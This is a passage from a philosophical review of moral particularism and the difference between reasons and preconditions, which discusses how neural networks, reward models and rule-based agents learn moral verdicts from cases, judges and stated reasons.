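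The two hypotheses needn't agree about other cases. Suppose a man can either cure his wife's headache or save one stranger's life. If the relationship is a separate reason and still weighs 1 here, he should cure the headache, which is absurd. If the relationship instead doubles the tiny weight of the headache, he should save the stranger. A supporter of the first hypothesis could reply that the relationship weighs less when less is at stake, but if she adjusts its weight to fit every case, her scores will be the same as her opponent's. So somebody who cares only about verdicts can use more of them to decide between the hypotheses while they disagree, and has nothing left to decide once they agree about every case.

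### Berker's charge and Lechler's reply

Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that particularists are in no position to insist on the importance of reasons, because they have no coherent notion of a reason. He is arguing against people who accept holism and also deny that any finite formula describes how reasons combine into a verdict.

Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, sets out Berker's argument and replies to it. Berker thinks that if a fact is a reason for an act, it must always improve the overall case for that act, though not necessarily by the reason's full weight. This holds automatically if we add up weights. But particularists say that nobody can write down the true formula for combining reasons, so Berker asks how they could know that it has this property.

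One possible answer is that the formula has many parts, each with the right property, although nobody can specify in finite terms which part applies where. Berker gives a counterexample. Suppose we normally add the weights of two reasons, but also subtract 500 whenever the first reason weighs exactly 10. In that case, the first reason appears to contribute +10. But 10 − 500 = −490 = −49 × 10, so we could instead multiply the first reason by −49 and drop the subtraction. The totals are identical, but the first reason now seems to count heavily against the act.

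Lechler replies that only some formulas have this problem. If a formula just added up reasons, except that it sometimes counted certain ones twice, particularists could know that every reason counted in the right direction without knowing when the doubling applied. She also denies that they need to know the whole formula to talk sensibly about reasons in a particular case.

A further difficulty is that Dancy himself thinks a reason against something can improve the overall case for it. Lechler defends him with the example of a bar with live music. The musicians are bad, which is a reason not to go. We then learn that they play folk music, which we don't particularly like, so we have another reason not to go. But we mind bad playing less in folk music. Suppose the bad playing counted for −6 before we learned this and −2 afterwards, and the folk music itself counts for −1. The total has risen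 from −6 to −3, although the new fact is a reason against going. Lechler calls the −1 the fact's direct contribution, and its effect on the other reason its indirect contribution. She argues that only the direct contribution has to be positive for a reason in favour and negative for a reason against.

This seems a good defence of the view that particularists can talk coherently about reasons. It also shows that reasons can be hard to infer from scores. Somebody who saw only that the score had gone up by 3 might conclude that we like folk music. In Berker's example, even the complete list of totals doesn't settle whether the first reason counts for or against the act. People who think that verdicts are enough can take this as evidence that the question isn't worth asking about a model.

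Berker's charge doesn't apply to a reward model itself, because a trained network is a finite formula. But if particularists are right that no finite formula captures morality, no network could be correct across an unlimited range of cases.

### Being right everywhere

A reward model assigns a score to each answer to a prompt. If two reward models gave the same score to every possible answer to every possible prompt, developers who used only those scores could train a language model with either and expect the same results. So if the scores are right everywhere, it doesn't matter how the model arrives at them. This argument is sound, but it assumes that the reward model won't be trained further. Two networks with identical scores can work differently inside, so further training might change their scores in different ways.

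The argument also deals with many of the objections in the previous section, because a reward model that gave the wrong scores to explanations of why he should give, or a high score to a plan to get his friend sacked, would not be right everywhere. But "everywhere" then has to include explanations and plans as well as verdicts about what to do, which makes the requirement extremely demanding.

Training data cover only some of these cases. Suppose that whenever a friend in the data needs money, the person asking for advice has some to spare. With N for her need and M for his spare money, as before, the formulas 4 × N and 4 × N × M fit the data equally well, but they differ by 4 points when the friend needs money and the person asking has none to spare. A model that learned the first formula would score every case in the data correctly but would still encourage people to give away money they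 need for rent.

Defenders reply that the model needs more data, not a distinction between reasons and preconditions. If developers add cases in which the giver is broke and the judges say he shouldn't give, the first formula no longer fits, and nobody has to tell the model that spare money is a precondition. Defenders can give the same reply about the measured failures of real models in new cases, at least where better coverage would have prevented them.

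The strength of this reply depends on how many facts can matter. If the handout is right that a reason rarely has more than three or four preconditions, developers could collect verdicts on every combination, since a reason and four preconditions, each present or absent, make only 32. Particularists think far more facts can matter. McKeever and Ridge quote Dancy's claim that there is no limit to the number of properties that can be important on occasion, and Margaret Little's claim that even the colour of a shoelace could matter in a rich enough story. Twenty true-or-false facts make more than a million combinations. If a model treated each combination as a separate complete reason, a version of Price's worry would apply, because most combinations would never occur twice and a verdict on one would provide no information about the others.

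Real networks generalise from one combination to others, which can work only if there is some pattern to find. McKeever and Ridge think there is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that people can judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of facts can be reasons, and a finite number of preconditions and disablers affect them in regular ways. Some critics reply that moral skill may fail in entirely new circumstances, in which case it would be unreasonable to expect a model to be right everywhere either.

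McKeever and Ridge describe the pattern in terms of reasons and preconditions, but a translation like Fehige's suggests that a model could store it as a short list of the combinations that matter. The model would have to learn that her need and his spare money matter together and that his shoelaces don't matter, but it wouldn't have to learn whether the need or the money is the reason.

The people who collect the data might still benefit from knowing which considerations are preconditions. A developer who knows that the friend's need counts only if the giver has spare money will look for cases in which the friend is in need and the giver is broke. A developer who knows only that money matters somehow may also collect many cases in which the friend needs nothing, which don't help distinguish the two formulas. The second developer will eventually reach the same result, but will pay for more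 verdicts.

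## The view that a network picks up the distinction from cases alone

If developers collect verdicts on enough well-chosen cases, a model can learn which combinations of facts matter. An optimist may expect it to also learn which of those facts are reasons and which are preconditions, without anyone labelling them. Philosophers argued about a version of this idea around 2000, and researchers have since run relevant experiments by training networks on moral cases. Most of those networks were tiny by today's standards, and none of the experiments tested preconditions directly.

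### Learning without principles

The idea began as a defence of particularism. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith had challenged particularists to explain how anyone learns the difference between right and wrong. They argued that we learn moral concepts from examples, and that only a generalist can believe the examples are similar in the way this learning requires. Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, replied that this inference is unsound. Marcello Guarini reports that Dancy also pointed to artificial neural networks as a possible model of such learning. Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes the hypothesis that a network might generalise from old cases to new ones without using any general moral standards. It would still follow rules, such as the procedure for adjusting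 its weights, but these aren't moral rules.

*Rules*, a paper on how people store moral knowledge, gives another argument for networks. If moral knowledge were a huge stock of rules, no biological creature could find and apply the relevant ones in real time. This counts against the idea that people search through a list of rules, but a network might still have learned something that a principle could describe.

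Jackson, Pettit and Smith think that if people can learn from a limited number of cases how to use "right" in new ones, there must be some pattern for them to pick up. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they argue against the thesis that right acts have nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms. They describe someone who judges an act wrong when she learns that it broke a promise, right when she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and wrong again when she learns that many more lives were lost as a result. Her verdict changes with each new fact, but not at random. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013), which offers a limited defence of the thesis, summarises their objection as the claim that the thesis conflicts with the platitude that words apply to things because of how the things are.

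This is encouraging for anyone who trains value models, but the argument is about patterns in verdicts. In the rent example, someone could learn the pattern without learning which fact was the reason.

A network can store the pattern in a single unit. Many networks use units that add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. With N for her need and M for his spare money, as before, a unit that computes N + M − 1 outputs 1 when both facts hold and 0 in the other three cases, so multiplying its output by 4 gives the scores in the rent example. This unit gives her need and his money equal weights. A unit that computes N + 5M − 5 gives the same four outputs, but uses his money more like a switch. The two units give different outputs only in intermediate cases. If he can spare half of what she needs (M = 0.5), the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs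 0. Both units fit the verdicts on the four original cases equally well, so the optimist has to hope that richer data would favor one of them.

### Guarini's network

Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion with a small network that he calls the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases also include one or more of six motives, such as revenge or self-defence, and one or more of eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. Guarini represents each person, act, motive and consequence as a different list of eight numbers, which he gives to the network.

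The network receives a case one phrase at a time. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. Another 24 "context" units copy the state of the hidden units after each phrase and feed it back with the next one, giving the network a short-term memory. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. For example, "Jill kills Jack to make money" has the target −1, but the target is 1 if she kills him in self-defence and to defend the innocent, and this saves many innocent lives.

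Guarini compared two ways of training a network. In one, the target stays at zero until the network has received the whole case. In the other, the network has to classify the case while it is still arriving. The second method was always faster and sometimes worked when the first failed completely. This matters for the optimist's claim because the better method gives the network verdicts on partial descriptions as well as whole cases. The comparisons that developers use to train reward models usually don't include verdicts on partial descriptions.

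For this experiment, Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. He doesn't give an overall accuracy, but he reports results for two groups of cases based on Judith Thomson's famous argument about abortion. In her example, you wake up connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months and will die if you disconnect yourself. Many people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson compares this to ending a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people reply that disconnecting the violinist only allows him to die, whereas abortion kills.

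Guarini labelled the cases as these people would. Allowing someone to die to be free of an imposed burden was permissible, and killing for the same purpose was not. After training on 4 cases of each kind, the network matched these labels on all 33 test cases of each kind. So it had learned to give opposite verdicts on cases that shared a motive or consequence but differed in the act.

### How the network arranged the cases

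Guarini also asked how someone can judge two cases differently and still find them similar. After the network processes a case, each of its 24 hidden units has a value, so the case corresponds to a point in 24-dimensional space. He used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these points vary most, and drew each of the 326 cases as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colours showed where the case lay along the first 14 directions.

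The first direction separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people generally moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end. The training did not specify which cases were alike, so this arrangement was a by-product of learning the verdicts.

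Guarini then measured how far one case lay from the centre of each group, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the group is spread out. In this case, Jill kills Jack to be free of an imposed burden, and as a result escapes nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified the killing as impermissible, as it had been trained to, but the case lay closer to the permissible group. He attributes this to the network weighing the features twice. The freedom outweighs the killing in the connections leading to the hidden units, but the reverse is true in the connections from there to the output.

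He considers a rival explanation, that killing-to-be-free counts against the act only as a whole and neither part contributes separately. To test this, he gave the network each part without the other. For "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, the output was "impermissible". He then replaced the verb with a list of numbers new to the network, leaving roughly "Jill ____ Jack and freedom from imposed burden results", and the output was "permissible". This suggests that the parts do contribute separately, with killing counting against the act and freedom from the burden counting in its favor. The second result would be more convincing alongside the output for "Jill ____ Jack" alone, since a network that classified any unfamiliar act as permissible would have given the same answer.

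The arrangement of the cases is better evidence. If the combination counted only as a whole, it would be hard to explain why adding a killing reliably moved a case one way and adding freedom from a burden moved it the other. Guarini also rules out the explanation that one kind of case was more common, because the training and test sets contained equal numbers of each.

### Contributory standards and holism

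Guarini concludes that "contributory standards" describe the network better than indivisible wholes do. A total standard settles the verdict by itself, so if killing is wrong in this sense, every killing is wrong. Under a contributory standard, killing only counts towards an act's being impermissible, and other facts may outweigh it. In the weak version that Guarini uses, a feature always contributes in the same direction, but the size of its contribution can vary from case to case.

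The experiment counts against a stronger form of holism than Dancy's, since he accepts default reasons. Guarini also argues generally against holists who reject defaults. If a feature's effect in one case were no guide to its effect in another, a learner would have to store every verdict separately and could not classify new cases. Dancy is sensitive to this worry, which is apparently part of why he discusses defaults.

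Guarini uses an example, rather than the network, to argue against Dancy's view that a default reason needs explaining only when it fails to count in the normal way. Suppose a large man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people inside can escape only by killing him. In a second version they can escape by wounding him gravely, and in a third by asking him to exert himself a little. Someone might judge all three acts permissible. But the killing is morally more like the wounding than like the request, and Guarini thinks this is because killing still counts against an act even when saving many lives outweighs it. People who thought the killing had stopped counting would need an explanation of why it still counts, even though it is counting in the normal way.

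In the cave example, if saving the others had disabled the reason against killing, the first case ought to resemble the third. Judgements about which cases are similar could therefore help to distinguish a disabled reason from an outweighed one in a way that verdicts alone do not. The positions of cases inside a trained network could also help, if those positions reflect moral similarity. Guarini acknowledges that he knows of no evidence about which measure of distance matches people's judgements of similarity between ethical situations.

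### Preconditions that never vary

None of this shows that the network learned the difference between a reason and a precondition. Its inputs were acts, motives and consequences, most of which are plausible reasons for or against an act. The inputs didn't include whether Jill could have done otherwise or whether anyone had forced her. Guarini writes that he had not done enough analysis to tell whether any of the features also strengthened or weakened others. The directions he found also depended on which verdicts he chose as targets, so they are evidence about what a network can learn rather than about how moral reasons work.

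To find reasons in the presence of preconditions, Guarini suggests removing only the other reasons from a case and leaving the preconditions in place. To find out what a promise contributes, for example, we would remove any killing or lying but leave in the person's ability to keep the promise. One traditional test instead asks what a feature would contribute if it were the only relevant fact. Dancy objects that this makes no sense for a promise, since whether the promise counts depends on other facts, such as that ability. Guarini's test works only if we already know which facts are the preconditions, and it fails if one fact is both a reason and a precondition for another reason. We therefore can't use it to discover the distinction in a network that has learned only from verdicts.

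In a note to *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) suggests that preconditions might be limited to very general background facts, such as being alive, being sentient and being able to do the act. The absence of duress or deception would then be part of what makes a promise count in favour of keeping it. This raises a further problem for the optimist, although Guarini doesn't present it as one. If he is right, the clearest preconditions hold in almost every case people would describe, and a network can't learn what depends on a fact that never varies in its training data. It could classify the Jack and Jill cases perfectly without learning whether its verdicts depend on their being able to act otherwise. Less general conditions, such as having money to spare, do vary, so a network might learn their effects.

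### Choices between groups of pedestrians

The Moral Machine, an online game, provides a much larger set of cases. Players decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it can't avoid killing someone. The game collected roughly forty million decisions involving twenty types of characters, including girls, old men, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. Two related 2019 studies by Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths used only the dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* used 12,478,340 of these choices, and the longer *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* used 15,226,477.

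Both studies compared a neural network with a simple choice model. The choice model gives each type of character a fixed value and adds up the values on each side. It then subtracts one penalty if saving that side requires the car to swerve, and another if the people on that side are crossing illegally. The difference between the two totals determines the probability that a player will save one side, using the same formula that links a reward model's scores to judges' choices. The network received the same facts but could combine them in any way that improved its predictions.

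The choice model predicted better on small samples, but the network overtook it with more than about 100,000 choices. Agrawal and colleagues then looked for dilemmas in which the two disagreed most. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, but it can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. Players saved the woman 78% of the time. The network predicted 80%, but the choice model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat.

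The researchers concluded that players treat a choice between humans and animals as a special type of dilemma. They also found that when the two sides differed mainly in age, players favoured the young more than the choice model predicted. These were two of six types that the game's designers had built in without telling the players. Adding all six to the choice model raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, compared with 77.4% for the network.

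In the longer study, Agrawal and colleagues repeated the process several times, adding new types and then combinations of types with swerving and crossing.

| Model | Accuracy on new choices |
|---|---|
| Fixed values and penalties | 75.6% |
| With the six types of dilemma | 76.0% |
| With further types | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two features | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three features | 76.8% |
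| Neural network | 76.8% |

Here the six types closed only a third of the accuracy gap, and the later additions closed the rest. The gap was small to begin with, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed how badly the simple model did on the pregnant woman and the cat, and might have thought it good enough.

The network seems to have learned the six types on its own. When the researchers supplied them as extra inputs, the network improved on small samples but not on large ones. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing predictions, not from looking inside the network as Guarini did. Still, the result is impressive because a type such as "humans against animals" depends on who is on both sides. The longer study estimates that these features are at least as complex as interactions among twenty inputs.

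The network hadn't just memorised the choices. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 players apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so, which suggests that something was wrong with the data for the first dilemma. The network predicted 17% for that dilemma.

### Types of dilemma as conditions

The type of dilemma behaves rather like a precondition, because it belongs to the whole choice and changes what the features of each side contribute. When a pregnant woman is on one side of the road and a cat is on the other, the cat's presence is not one of the woman's merits, but it affects how much her being human counts. If the cat were replaced by another human, being human would not favour either of them.

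But the experiments show only that the features interact, not which fact is the reason or how the other fact affects it. The choice model with six types represents "humans against animals" as a bonus for the human side and leaves the penalty for crossing illegally unchanged. On this description, the woman's illegal crossing still counts against her, but the bonus outweighs it. Alternatively, illegal crossing could count for nothing when the alternative is to save a cat. Both descriptions predict that most players will save her, but they make different claims about reasons.

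The researchers write that when the sides differ mainly in age, information about crossing and swerving is less relevant. This too could mean either that the penalties for crossing and swerving have less weight in these cases or that the same weight has less effect on a side's chance of being saved. With the formula they use, subtracting 1 from a side's total lowers that chance from 50% to 27% if the sides were evenly matched, but only from 95% to about 88% if that side was the strong favourite. To show that the weight differs, one would have to compare the penalty's effect on the totals across types of case. The combinations added in the later rounds allow this effect to differ, and they improved the fit, so some of the weights probably depend on the type.

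The most promising candidate for a precondition involves children. Suppose a player must save either a girl or an old woman, and then faces the same choice with an adult woman added to each side. If each character had a fixed value, the two extra women would cancel out and the result would be the same both times. The researchers found that this was roughly true unless the side with the girl was crossing illegally. In that case, players penalised that side more when it included an adult. The researchers then registered predictions for a follow-up experiment, which confirmed three of the four differences they expected and seven of the eight cases in which they expected no difference.

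The researchers suggest that players excuse children because children often don't know that they are doing wrong. If so, illegal crossing counts against someone only if they have this knowledge, which makes the knowledge a precondition. It wouldn't count against a person who was crossing legally. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers took it from legal theory, and the players only chose whom to save. Players may have blamed the adult for leading a child into the road, which would be a separate reason against saving that side. The choices also show that illegal crossing counted less against children, but not necessarily that it didn't count at all. If it still counted, the knowledge would be a modifier rather than a precondition.

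Other interactions in the data look more like prejudice. When there was no crossing signal, players treated an athlete in the car's path about halfway between someone crossing legally and someone crossing illegally, but they treated a large person almost like someone crossing illegally. There was a similar difference between women and men. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that players wanted to save the people they valued more, and interpreted the missing signal accordingly. Being athletic is not a plausible precondition for getting the benefit of the doubt. Yet a network that fits the choices well will learn this interaction along with the one about children, and it can't tell from the choices alone that one is a moral condition and the other a bias.

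### Moral judgements about text

Guarini and Agrawal's group decided in advance which facts their networks would receive. A system that reads ordinary text has to find the relevant facts first, and a short phrase can change the moral judgement. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained a system called Delphi on people's moral judgements. In their example, "helping a friend" is generally good, but "helping a friend spread fake news" is not. They report that Delphi generalised well to new situations. As with the cat, though, getting both verdicts right does not show whether the fake news removes the reason to help or outweighs it.

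A later result makes it doubtful that such systems reliably get even the verdicts right. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) tested classifiers trained on the Moral Stories dataset. Small edits that changed the correct label, some of only three to five words, reduced accuracy from 99.8% to as low as 51%, about chance for two labels. Fitzgerald did not choose the edits to test preconditions, so the result bears on them only by inference. But a precondition is often about as short as these edits. "He can't pay his own rent" is six words long, and a classifier that overlooked them would label giving his money away as the right choice.

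## The view that the distinction must be built in or asked for

If developers can't tell from verdicts which fact is the reason and which is the precondition, they have to either build the roles of different facts into the system or ask human judges for more than a choice.

Researchers have tried both approaches, mostly with simulated robots or invented cases. They wanted agents that could justify their actions, or reward models that needed less data or ignored spurious features. Few were thinking about preconditions, so their results bear on the distinction mainly by inference, although some of their designs represent preconditions separately.

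### Rules, priorities and exclusions

The philosopher John Horty treats a reason as the premise of a default rule, which is a rule that an agent should follow unless something interferes. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, set out the simpler version of his logic. It consists of background facts, default rules that lead from a fact to an act, and priorities between some of the rules. Two rules might be enough for the rent example:

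- Need rule: if your friend needs money, give her some.
- Rent rule: if your own rent is due, pay it.

Suppose the rent rule has priority. The logic then determines which rules the man should follow. A rule is triggered if its premise holds. It is defeated if a triggered rule with higher priority requires something incompatible. It is conflicted if the background facts, together with the rules he has already accepted, contradict what it requires. A rule is binding if it is triggered but neither defeated nor conflicted. A set of rules is a "proper scenario" if, once he accepts it, the binding rules are exactly those in the set.

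If his rent is due, his friend needs money and he can afford both, then both rules are binding, and he ought to pay his rent and help her. If he can afford only one, that limit goes into the background facts. The rent rule then defeats the need rule, and he ought only to pay his rent. If neither rule had priority, there would be two proper scenarios, one for each rule. On the version of Horty's account that Baum and colleagues adopt, he ought then to either pay his rent or help her.

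Neither rule mentions spare money. Whether he has any only determines whether the rules conflict. This gives the right verdicts, but it treats her need as an outweighed reason rather than as a fact that is no longer a reason.

Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) also describes rules that exclude other rules. We could add "If you have no money to spare, set the need rule aside." A rule is then triggered only if its premise holds and no accepted rule excludes it. The exclusion rule never recommends an act, and it has no effect when the friend needs nothing. The lack of a precondition should behave the same way, so Horty's full theory can represent preconditions separately from reasons. Baum and colleagues use only the version with fixed priorities.

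### An agent that learns from a moral judge

Baum and colleagues designed an agent that combines this logic with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The agent must carry a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about, and some fall into the water and will drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent moves onto a part of the bridge where somebody is standing, it pushes that person in.

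At each step, the agent receives a list of the morally relevant facts, such as "a person is drowning". It works out which rules are binding, picking one proper scenario at random if there are several. A filter called a "moral shield" then removes every move that would break those rules. The agent chooses among the remaining moves as usual, by expected reward.

In the hard case, one person is drowning and another is standing on the bridge, blocking the way. Suppose the agent has learned to wait when the bridge is occupied and to rescue people who are drowning, but has no priority between the two rules. It may happen to choose waiting, in which case the shield removes the move towards the drowning person. A "moral judge" then tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The agent adds this rule if it didn't already have it, and either way ranks it above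 every rule in the scenario it had followed. The agent starts with no rules and learns them all this way.

Earlier systems filtered an agent's moves using a fixed set of norms. The researchers answer the objection that somebody has to write the rules by letting them accumulate from corrections, and argue that telling someone what she did wrong and why comes naturally to people. But developers still have to supply the list of relevant facts and specify which moves would begin to fulfil each obligation. The researchers also acknowledge that human judges may be inconsistent, and leave that problem to future work. They plan to start with an automatic judge that follows handwritten rules.

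Their design does treat one precondition, ability, separately. By their definitions, if no sequence of moves would rescue the drowning person, the agent adds this to its background facts and the rescue rule no longer binds it. Having spare money is different, because a man with only enough money for his rent is still able to give it away.

Other preconditions would be hard to teach, because the judge gives feedback only when the agent has violated an obligation. Suppose the agent has learned to keep promises, and it keeps one it was forced to make. If keeping the promise was permissible but not required, the judge gives no feedback, and the agent will go on treating forced promises as binding. If keeping it was wrong, the judge has to name some other obligation and the reason for it, and the agent will rank that obligation above the promise. The agent doesn't learn in either case that duress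 cancels a promise. Developers could avoid this by giving the agent "free promise" as a single fact, but that would be the atomist's complete reason, with the precondition included, and the developers would need to know about the precondition already.

Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes a first working version of the agent. One unit works out the agent's obligations and passes them to specialised modules. A shield can enforce the prohibition on pushing people off the bridge, since the agent only has to avoid certain moves. Rescuing somebody takes a series of moves, so a separately trained network handles it.

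Dargasz reports that in initial tests the agent learned its rules from feedback and acted on them. She also considers the approach promising compared with a popular alternative, in which an agent receives one reward for its task and another for behaving morally. But the moral judge in her tests was a rule-following program, so the tests are evidence that an agent can recover a set of rules from feedback that names reasons, not that people would reliably give such feedback.

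### Estimating the weights of reasons

Priorities between rules also don't allow several modest reasons to add up and outweigh a bigger one, because a rule with higher priority defeats every lower rule that conflicts with it, however many there are. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit make this criticism of Horty in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* and use numerical weights instead.

In their model, reasons count for or against options. Three other kinds of fact affect the weights of reasons without counting for or against anything themselves. An "undercutter" is a disabler, which reduces a reason's weight to zero. "Amplifiers" and "attenuators" are modifiers. Amplifiers increase a reason's weight, and attenuators reduce it. Their example is a choice between eating a piece of cake and giving it to your niece.

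| Fact | Role | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| You promised your mother you would eat the cake | Reason to eat it | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | Reason to eat it | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | Reason to give it to her | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | Reason to give it to her | 2 |
| She stole a toy from another child | Reason against giving it to her | 3 |
| She regrets stealing the toy | Attenuates the theft | 2 |
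| Your mother has released you from the promise | Undercuts the promise | 3 |

On the simplest of their four formulas, her regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, and your mother's release reduces the weight of the promise to 0. Giving her the cake then scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and eating it yourself scores 2, so you should give it to her. If your mother had not released you, both options would score 4 and either would be permissible. The undercutter has a weight of 3, but any positive weight would cancel the promise completely.

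Developers specify the role of each fact, and an algorithm estimates the weights from cases with known verdicts. It starts with ten sets of weights and counts how many training cases each set gets right. It then keeps some of the best sets, recombines others and makes random changes, and repeats this for 100 rounds.

Alcaraz and colleagues trained the method on 200 computer-generated cases and tested it on 300, each with five options. It was right about 90% of the time with 50 relevant facts and well over 80% of the time with 100. Accuracy hardly fell when they replaced correct answers in the training data with random ones, each with a probability of up to 40%.

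This was surprising enough that they tried giving every fact the same weight instead of learning the weights. The model still got between 62% and 73% of cases right, depending on the formula, so much of the accuracy came from knowing the roles in advance. Estimating the weights added roughly 22 to 28 percentage points, less than the 30 to 40 points they mention in their discussion.

The distinction between reasons and other facts may not explain all of this. The roles also specify which option each reason favours, and the experiment did not test the value of this information separately from that of knowing the undercutters and modifiers. The test cases also came from the same structure that the algorithm received, so it never had to handle a fact in the wrong role.

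The algorithm would not be good at correcting such a mistake. If an expert wrongly labelled the niece's regret as an undercutter, almost any weight the algorithm chose would make her regret cancel the theft completely. The opposite mistake is easier to correct with the simplest formula, because an attenuator heavier than a reason reduces that reason's weight to zero. With the other three formulas, a single attenuator can divide a reason's weight by six at most. So the difference between a precondition and a modifier depends partly on a formula the developers choose for other purposes.

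Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that professional ethicists or other experts could supply the roles. They are optimistic about this but want to investigate how good and how consistent the experts would be. They also acknowledge that the framework is not ready for practical use. In an earlier system called GenEth, experts also chose the relevant features, but the system treated all features as the same kind of thing, so the experts had less to disagree about than they would if they also had to assign roles.

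### Asking when a feature matters

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, asked ordinary users about pairs of situations instead of asking experts to label facts. In their example, a robot arm in a kitchen can pass freely over the stove when it is off, but should keep its distance when the stove is hot. They assume that the user's preference for safety over speed stays the same, and that the context only changes how much distance from the stove matters. Many other methods would learn a separate reward function for each situation.

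Their method uses a small network for each feature, such as distance from the stove. The network takes the feature and the rest of the situation as input and outputs a "calibrated" value between 0 and 1. When the stove is off, the network for distance should output the same value at every distance. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated features. The weights represent how much the user cares about each feature, and the networks represent when it matters.

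To train those networks, the researchers show the user two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, or whether there is no difference. If the feature is distance from a laptop and the robot is carrying a mug, the user might choose a situation with an empty mug over one in which a full mug is close to the laptop. If the feature is distance from the stove and the stove is off in both situations, the user should answer that there is no difference, wherever the arm is. These questions are much closer than ordinary comparisons to asking about preconditions, because the user judges one feature across different contexts.

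In simulations with artificial users, the robot carried a block, a cup or a kitchen utensil. The researchers compared their method, which used calibrated features, with others that learned from ordinary preferences for up to 50 different tasks. All the methods received the same number of preliminary questions: 100 when the context affected one feature and 300 when it affected three. They then learned new preferences from further comparisons. The method with calibrated features needed a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and it was up to 15% more accurate with only five to ten.

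The tenfold saving does not count the preliminary questions, so it is most useful when a robot must learn many preferences that depend on the context in the same way. The advantage was also smaller when the context affected all three features. When it affected only one, the researchers assumed that users could identify that feature, and asked all the preliminary questions about it.

In the simulations, the learned feature still treated distance from the stove as relevant when the stove was off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues attribute failures like this to random sampling, which can miss important situations. In this case, the stove's heat was a random number between 0 and 1, and distance was supposed to become irrelevant only at exactly 0, which random sampling would almost never produce. The method therefore learned that heat makes distance more important, but not that some heat is a precondition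 for distance to matter. The researchers suggest choosing the questions more carefully.

They also tried the method with twelve people, who answered 100 questions about how far a robot with a utensil should stay from a person and 100 about its distance from a stove. The participants then rated the uncalibrated feature and models trained on their first 25, 50 or 100 answers, without knowing which was which. They rated all the calibrated versions higher than the uncalibrated feature, and ratings improved between 25 and 50 answers and then levelled off. Here the context took only a few fixed values, and the researchers did not see the failure from the simulations.

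The participants wanted different things. For distance from the person, six of the twelve broadly agreed and the other six had five different preferences among them. For distance from the stove, seven agreed and five had preferences of their own. If people disagree this much about when a robot's distance from a stove matters, developers can't safely ask a few experts to settle the preconditions for everyone.

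Calibrated features represent the effects of context separately, but they don't separate preconditions from modifiers. The same networks can represent a precondition by making a feature irrelevant in some contexts, or a modifier by making the feature less important. The researchers see the gradual effect as an advantage over an earlier method that only switched features on and off. But to find out whether the robot had learned an on-off condition, a user would have to examine the learned function at the point where the stove turns off, which is where the simulated version failed.

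### Asking which features mattered

A more direct way to find out why people prefer something is to ask them. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, using an imaginary task of choosing between mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. People said which of two mushrooms they preferred, compared them feature by feature, and described which features were important to their choice.

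The researchers infer that any feature a person does not mention was irrelevant to that choice. If somebody mentions only colour, the researchers swap the two mushrooms' weights and assume that her preference would stay the same. This turns one answer into several training examples. In a study with 36 people, the method learned more accurate rewards from the same number of choices, especially when few features mattered. People who gave descriptions did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than people who only made choices.

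The inference is reasonable for mushrooms, but it would be risky for preconditions. Suppose a woman compares two gifts. In the first, the recipient needs money and the giver can spare it. In the second, the recipient needs nothing and the giver has nothing to spare. She prefers the first "because the recipient needs the money". Since she did not mention the givers' finances, the method would swap them between the two gifts. It would then train the model to prefer a gift to someone in need from a giver who can't afford it over a gift to someone who needs nothing from a giver who can. These two gifts are equally pointless on the scores in the rent example.

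Peng and colleagues saw that an unmentioned feature might matter elsewhere, so they chose the more cautious of two versions of their method, which swaps only the values that appear in the comparison. This version still goes wrong in the example of the two gifts, because a precondition can matter to a choice without being what the person would mention. Their reward is also a sum of separate values for each feature, so it could not represent a precondition even if people mentioned it. They acknowledge that some preferences don't break down into preferences about features, and leave a full analysis to future work.

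### Adding reasons to comparisons

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use stated reasons to prevent a reward model from relying on features that merely accompany the preferred option. In their example, a user always prefers a robot to pick up a large red box rather than a small blue one. A model trained on these choices alone can't distinguish a preference for size from a preference for colour, but it can if the user adds "because it is larger".

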